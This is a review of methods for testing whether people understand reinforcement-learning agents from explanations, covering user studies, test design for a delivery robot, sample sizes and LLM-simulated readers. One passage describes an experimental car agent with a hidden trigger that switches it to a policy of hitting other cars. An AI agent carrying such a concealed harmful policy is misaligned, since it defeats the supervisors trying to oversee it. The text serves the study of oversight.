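In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings with their ability to tell what an agent was trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it scored best by dying quickly.

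The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw a game state with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Answers given with confidence | Confident answers that were correct | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
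| Text and graph of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the image that most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Each guess had a 25% chance of being right, so about 68 people would get at least one of their four answers right by guessing. With the description of the next action, 72 people did so, and with the influence map, 67 did.

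People's ratings were a poor guide for a designer choosing between explanations. People rated the description of the agent's next action almost as highly as the video, although the description barely helped them. They gave the reward forecast their lowest ratings, although it came second for accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how easy or understandable people found an explanation, and only a weak one between accuracy and confidence. When people felt "very confident" after reading the agent's next action, they were right 21% of the time.

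### Patterns in the wrong answers

People shown the video mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that pursued pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 answers against 41). The two behave similarly because the second agent also eats dots on its way to a pill or a ghost.

With the reward forecast, people identified the agent whose goal was to die about half the time and did little better than chance on the other three. Only that agent's forecast was negative, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. The average accuracy of 34.9% is therefore weak evidence that people understood the agents' strategies.

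With the influence map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the neural network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal, which would be a case of projection. But if people were only guessing, the most common answer would be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time, so the result could be due to chance.

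People also seemed reluctant to believe that an agent wanted to lose. After reading its next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, but "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect a bias towards goals that make sense to a human player. That can't be the whole explanation, because people chose "pills and ghosts", a sensible goal, only 59 times. They may have defaulted to what they considered the normal way to play.

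This habit can be mistaken for understanding. People identified the agent whose goal was to survive from its next action 46.5% of the time, well above chance, but they also chose "survive" for about 33% of the agents that had other goals. Even when people saw the video, 49 of 100 answers about the agent whose goal was to die named either survival or hunting ghosts. Someone who sees an agent run into a ghost may conclude that it tried to escape and failed. If supervisors reason the same way about a system with a harmful goal, they will interpret signs of that goal as mistakes.

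The low scores may partly reflect the study's design. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly. Every group also saw an explanation, so it is unclear what people would have guessed from the game state alone.

### When people can predict but don't check

Researchers who test readers instead of asking them for ratings still have to choose the right test. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal. The AI explained its answers by showing either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

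One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time with both ingredient lists and similar meals as explanations, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In a separate experiment, 65 people made their own judgements about the meals, with the AI's advice and explanations. Of these, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals.

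The prediction test did not show this difference, and participants in the second experiment preferred the worse explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the advice. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. When they asked 11 more people to think aloud while judging meals, most preferred the similar meals, as the prediction group had. Speaking may have made them think harder, so a think-aloud study can misrepresent ordinary use.

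Asking readers to predict the agent's behaviour is still the most direct way to find out what they have inferred. Researchers also need a decision task to test whether readers use those inferences without being prompted.

### What each test measures

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several tests of what people can do with an explanation. This table combines some of those tests with others from research on agents.

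| Reader's task | Inference tested | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | How the agent responds to a particular state | Longer plans, and whether the answer was easy to guess |
| Identify the goal | What the agent is trying to achieve | Whether the reader can predict specific moves |
| Find a fault | When or why the agent goes wrong | How often it goes wrong, and how it normally behaves |
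| Choose between agents | Which one is better overall | Where the chosen agent fails |
| Decide when to take control | Whether the agent can handle this state | Why the reader thinks so, and how much they dislike risk |
| Work with the agent | Whether the reader can coordinate with it | Wrong beliefs that the reader's own skill makes up for |

Asking people to predict an agent's next action is the closest equivalent to testing counterfactual simulatability, and the quizzes used to personalise summaries include the same kind of question. This test works in almost any environment with a manageable number of actions. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone can predict many of them without knowing what they are for. Gyevnar and Towers also point out that researchers can't use this test on an explanation that includes the next action, or ask readers to identify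 the goal when the explanation names it, because readers could just copy the answer.

A test between these extremes could ask readers to predict the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge to protect a farmer. This would suit long tasks, but there is no agreed method for establishing an agent's true sub-goals. A test could also ask readers which change to a state would make the agent act differently.

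Tests that ask people to find the cause of a fault are suited to developers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in four simulated worlds where the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected. That group identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% for guessing.

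This is strong evidence that the images helped people diagnose the failure, but they could do so partly by spotting the difference between the actual scene and the expected one. The result doesn't show that people could predict what the agent would do when something else moved. People who saw the images also rated their trust higher, although the agent had failed in every video. They may have been rating the error reports rather than the agent, but we can't tell from the ratings.

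An agent's behaviour is harder to infer when it depends on a hidden trigger. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on followed a second policy that tried to hit other cars. Eight students searched for the trigger by requesting clips of particular situations, and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Six of the eight revised their first idea, and four of those six improved on it. Only one of the five revised hers. The groups were small, so this only suggests that readers test their beliefs more when they can ask for evidence.

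Participants may also find real faults that the researchers did not plant. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) let people report any abnormal behaviour and used peer review to decide which reports were valid. It also had participants take an agent's place in a game and measured how often they won. A win rate is a realistic measure of teamwork, but a good player can win without understanding the other agents.

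Explanations can also change people's behaviour without significantly changing their ratings. Seeing a driving policy's critical states affected when people took control from it, but had no significant effect on their trust ratings.

Indirect measures are poor substitutes for any of these tests. Gyevnar and Towers describe response time as easy to measure but very noisy. In the Ms. Pacman study, it differed between right and wrong answers for only one of the four explanations. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements did not distinguish them reliably.

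### A test for a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to test a summary made of ten clips of a delivery robot crossing roads. It should first write down what a supervisor is meant to infer from the clips, such as which crossings the robot will need help with. It also has to define "need help", perhaps as failing to cross within a minute or making a driver brake. People's own standards can shift while an agent works, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found when participants changed their minds about what counted as a correct result. One participant noticed an error in a list of recipes but thought it acceptable, and it would be wrong to score that person as having missed it.

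Participants predict what the robot will do at a few crossings before watching the clips, and at different crossings afterwards. They always commit to an answer before learning what the robot did. The early predictions show what people already believed. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a similar design. People watched a normal agent and one that was blind to part of a game, and said which was faulty and what it could not see. They then studied explanations and described the agents again.

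People may improve through practice, so the company also needs a group that sees no summary. Gyevnar and Towers recommend such a group because it helps detect guessing and any bias towards particular answers. Another group reads only a statistic, such as "the robot handles 95% of crossings without help". If people who watch ten clips predict no better than people who read that one sentence, the clips have added nothing to their predictions.

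Each participant could then judge nine crossings: three ordinary ones, three rare ones that resemble something in the clips, and three with a condition that the clips omit, such as snow. The ordinary crossings test whether the clips have made people needlessly suspicious. The rare ones test whether people can apply what they saw to a new case. A careful participant should be unsure about the last three, so low confidence on those is scored favourably.

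If the company picked crossings at random, someone who always answered "it will cope" would score about 95%, because failures are rare. The company therefore has to include more failures than a random sample would, tell every group that it has done so, and then adjust the results to the real failure rate.

The company should also test clips of a second robot with a known fault, such as a hidden trigger like the one in the driving experiment, and choose those clips by the same method. If people trust both robots equally in the cases where only one fails, the clips reassure people whether or not the robot is reliable. People can miss even an obvious limitation when they are given explanations. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with a deliberately impaired system that answers questions about images, and reports that people struggled to form an accurate picture of its abilities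 even in a simple case.

Accuracy alone would hide the difference between the two summaries in this invented example.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that readers expected the robot to handle (over-trust) | 70% | 30% |
| Successes that readers expected to be failures (under-trust) | 10% | 50% |
| Correct answers when half of the test cases are failures | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers at the real failure rate of 5% | 87% | 51% |
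| Failures missed in 1,000 crossings | 35 | 15 |
| Needless interventions in 1,000 crossings | 95 | 475 |

Summary B would prevent 20 more failures but lead to 380 more needless interventions, so it is the better choice only if a failure does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless intervention. Readers of both summaries expect success 20 percentage points more often when the robot succeeds than when it fails, so by this measure they are equally good at telling successes from failures. Readers of Summary B are more suspicious overall.

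Participants should say how confident they are in each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. A supervisor who is 55% sure that the robot will cope may check again, but one who is 95% sure probably won't. The company can compare confidence with accuracy separately for ordinary, rare and omitted cases, since people may be well calibrated on ordinary cases and badly overconfident on omitted ones. Some participants should supervise the robot without making predictions, and lose money for both missed failures and needless interventions. This would show whether they use what they learned when they are free to ignore it.

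### How many people to recruit

Suppose people without a summary answer half of the questions correctly, and the company wants to detect a rise to 60%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size), the number of independent answers that each group needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385 .$$

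Nine answers from one person are correlated, because someone who misunderstands the robot will probably get several of them wrong. If each person gives $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $r$, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. With nine answers and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.8. Each group then needs about 693 answers, or 77 people. Three groups need 231 people, and also testing a faulty robot with separate groups doubles that to 462.

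Asking each person more questions only modestly reduces the number of people needed. With 18 answers per person, each group needs about 58 people, and no number of questions would bring that below about 39. If the correlation is 0.3, nine answers per person require about 145 people. The company should estimate the correlation in a pilot study before settling on a number.

Scoring over-trust separately also requires more people, because only the failures count towards it. If four of the nine crossings are failures, detecting a change from 50% to 60% on those four requires about 125 people per group.

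Small studies can detect only large effects. The study of personalised summaries for robots had 15 people per group. With groups of that size and nine answers per person, a test would have 80% power only if accuracy rose from 50% to about 72%. A non-significant result from a study of that size is weak evidence that a summary doesn't help.

The calculation also treats the crossings as fixed. If everyone judges the same nine, recruiting more people gives a better estimate for those nine but not for other crossings. The company should draw each person's questions from a larger pool. Towers and colleagues drew questions from 80 combinations of game state and goal, and collected five answers per combination for each kind of explanation.

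### Simulated readers

Studies on this scale are uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 16 of which included a study with people. A language model can stand in for a reader and answer far more questions than people would tolerate. *ConSim* (2025) used models this way to compare explanations at a much larger scale, but states that models do not replace studies with people.

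Simulated readers are least risky when researchers use them to prepare a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 simulated participants with different biographies, so that researchers can read the participants' reasoning and check whether they interpreted a question as intended. The company might find that some take "cope" to mean crossing safely and others arriving on time. The researchers should confirm such a problem with a few people, but a false alarm does little harm at this stage.

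*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of a common alternative, in which researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting and then rely on the model alone in another. It cites Cui and colleagues, who compared models with people on 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. If the same is true of summaries, a developer who tests a useless summary on simulated readers will often conclude that it works.

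A model can be nearly right about each group and still be badly wrong about the difference between them. Suppose people answer 50% of questions correctly without a summary and 52% with it, while simulated readers score 49% and 60%. The simulation is off by at most 8 percentage points for either group, but it gives an improvement of 11 points instead of 2. Hullman and colleagues identify this as a general problem that arises whenever a model's errors vary with the conditions researchers are comparing.

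To validate simulated readers, researchers should put people and models through the same conditions and compare the effect of the summary as well as the average scores. They should also compare rates of over-trust and under-trust and how much the answers vary, since models' answers tend to vary less than people's. The materials should be new, because a model may have seen the results of a published experiment during training.

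*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, ran simulated users alongside real ones in two ways. Some simulated users ranked conversations that people had already had, while others held their own conversations before ranking them. The second method is closer to real use because the simulated user gets no help from what a person chose to say. The equivalent for summaries is a simulated reader that chooses which clips or parts of a log to examine.

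A model that imitates one group of people well may fail with another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people for each combination of age and dialect or country, and concluded that the simulated users are unreliable proxies. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. Newer models may do better, but each still needs to be compared with the people who will read the summaries.

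Researchers can also use the human answers to correct the simulated ones. In a simple version of what Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, the estimate for one group is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar{h} - \bar{s}\big)_{\text{shared}} ,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the simulated readers' average score, $\bar{h}$ is people's average score, and "shared" refers to a random sample of questions that both have answered. If simulated readers score 60% on 2,000 questions, and on 400 of them they score 61% while people score 53%, the corrected estimate is 52%. Researchers have to make this correction separately for each group. It saves money only if the simulated answers closely follow people's answers to the same questions, and Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest when people's behaviour varies a lot.

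A simulated reader's most serious weakness is that it can share its designer's wrong assumptions. In Lage and colleagues' grid world, a simulated reader that inferred goals scored far higher than people on the summary built for it. But the same model was used both to choose the examples and to answer the test, so its high score gave no sign that it was a poor model of people.

Language models don't follow such a fixed formula, but the designer still decides what to tell them. If a designer assumes that only colour matters and describes the grid as a list of coloured tiles, a simulated reader is unlikely to suppose that the agent is heading for the centre of the screen, as some people did. A simulated reader would also read every line of a work report that a tired programmer would skim. And it may predict an agent's mistakes only because it makes similar ones itself, as the language models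 tested by Poché and colleagues probably did with text classifiers.

Hullman and colleagues report that language models' decisions often fit theories of rational choice better than people's do. Simulated readers might therefore allow for the cases that a summary leaves out, which many people forget to do, and a designer who tested only on simulated readers would see no reason to add a label. Giving the model only the video and instructions that people receive would reduce this advantage. The company could also ask someone who did not design the summary to write the prompts and choose the test cases.
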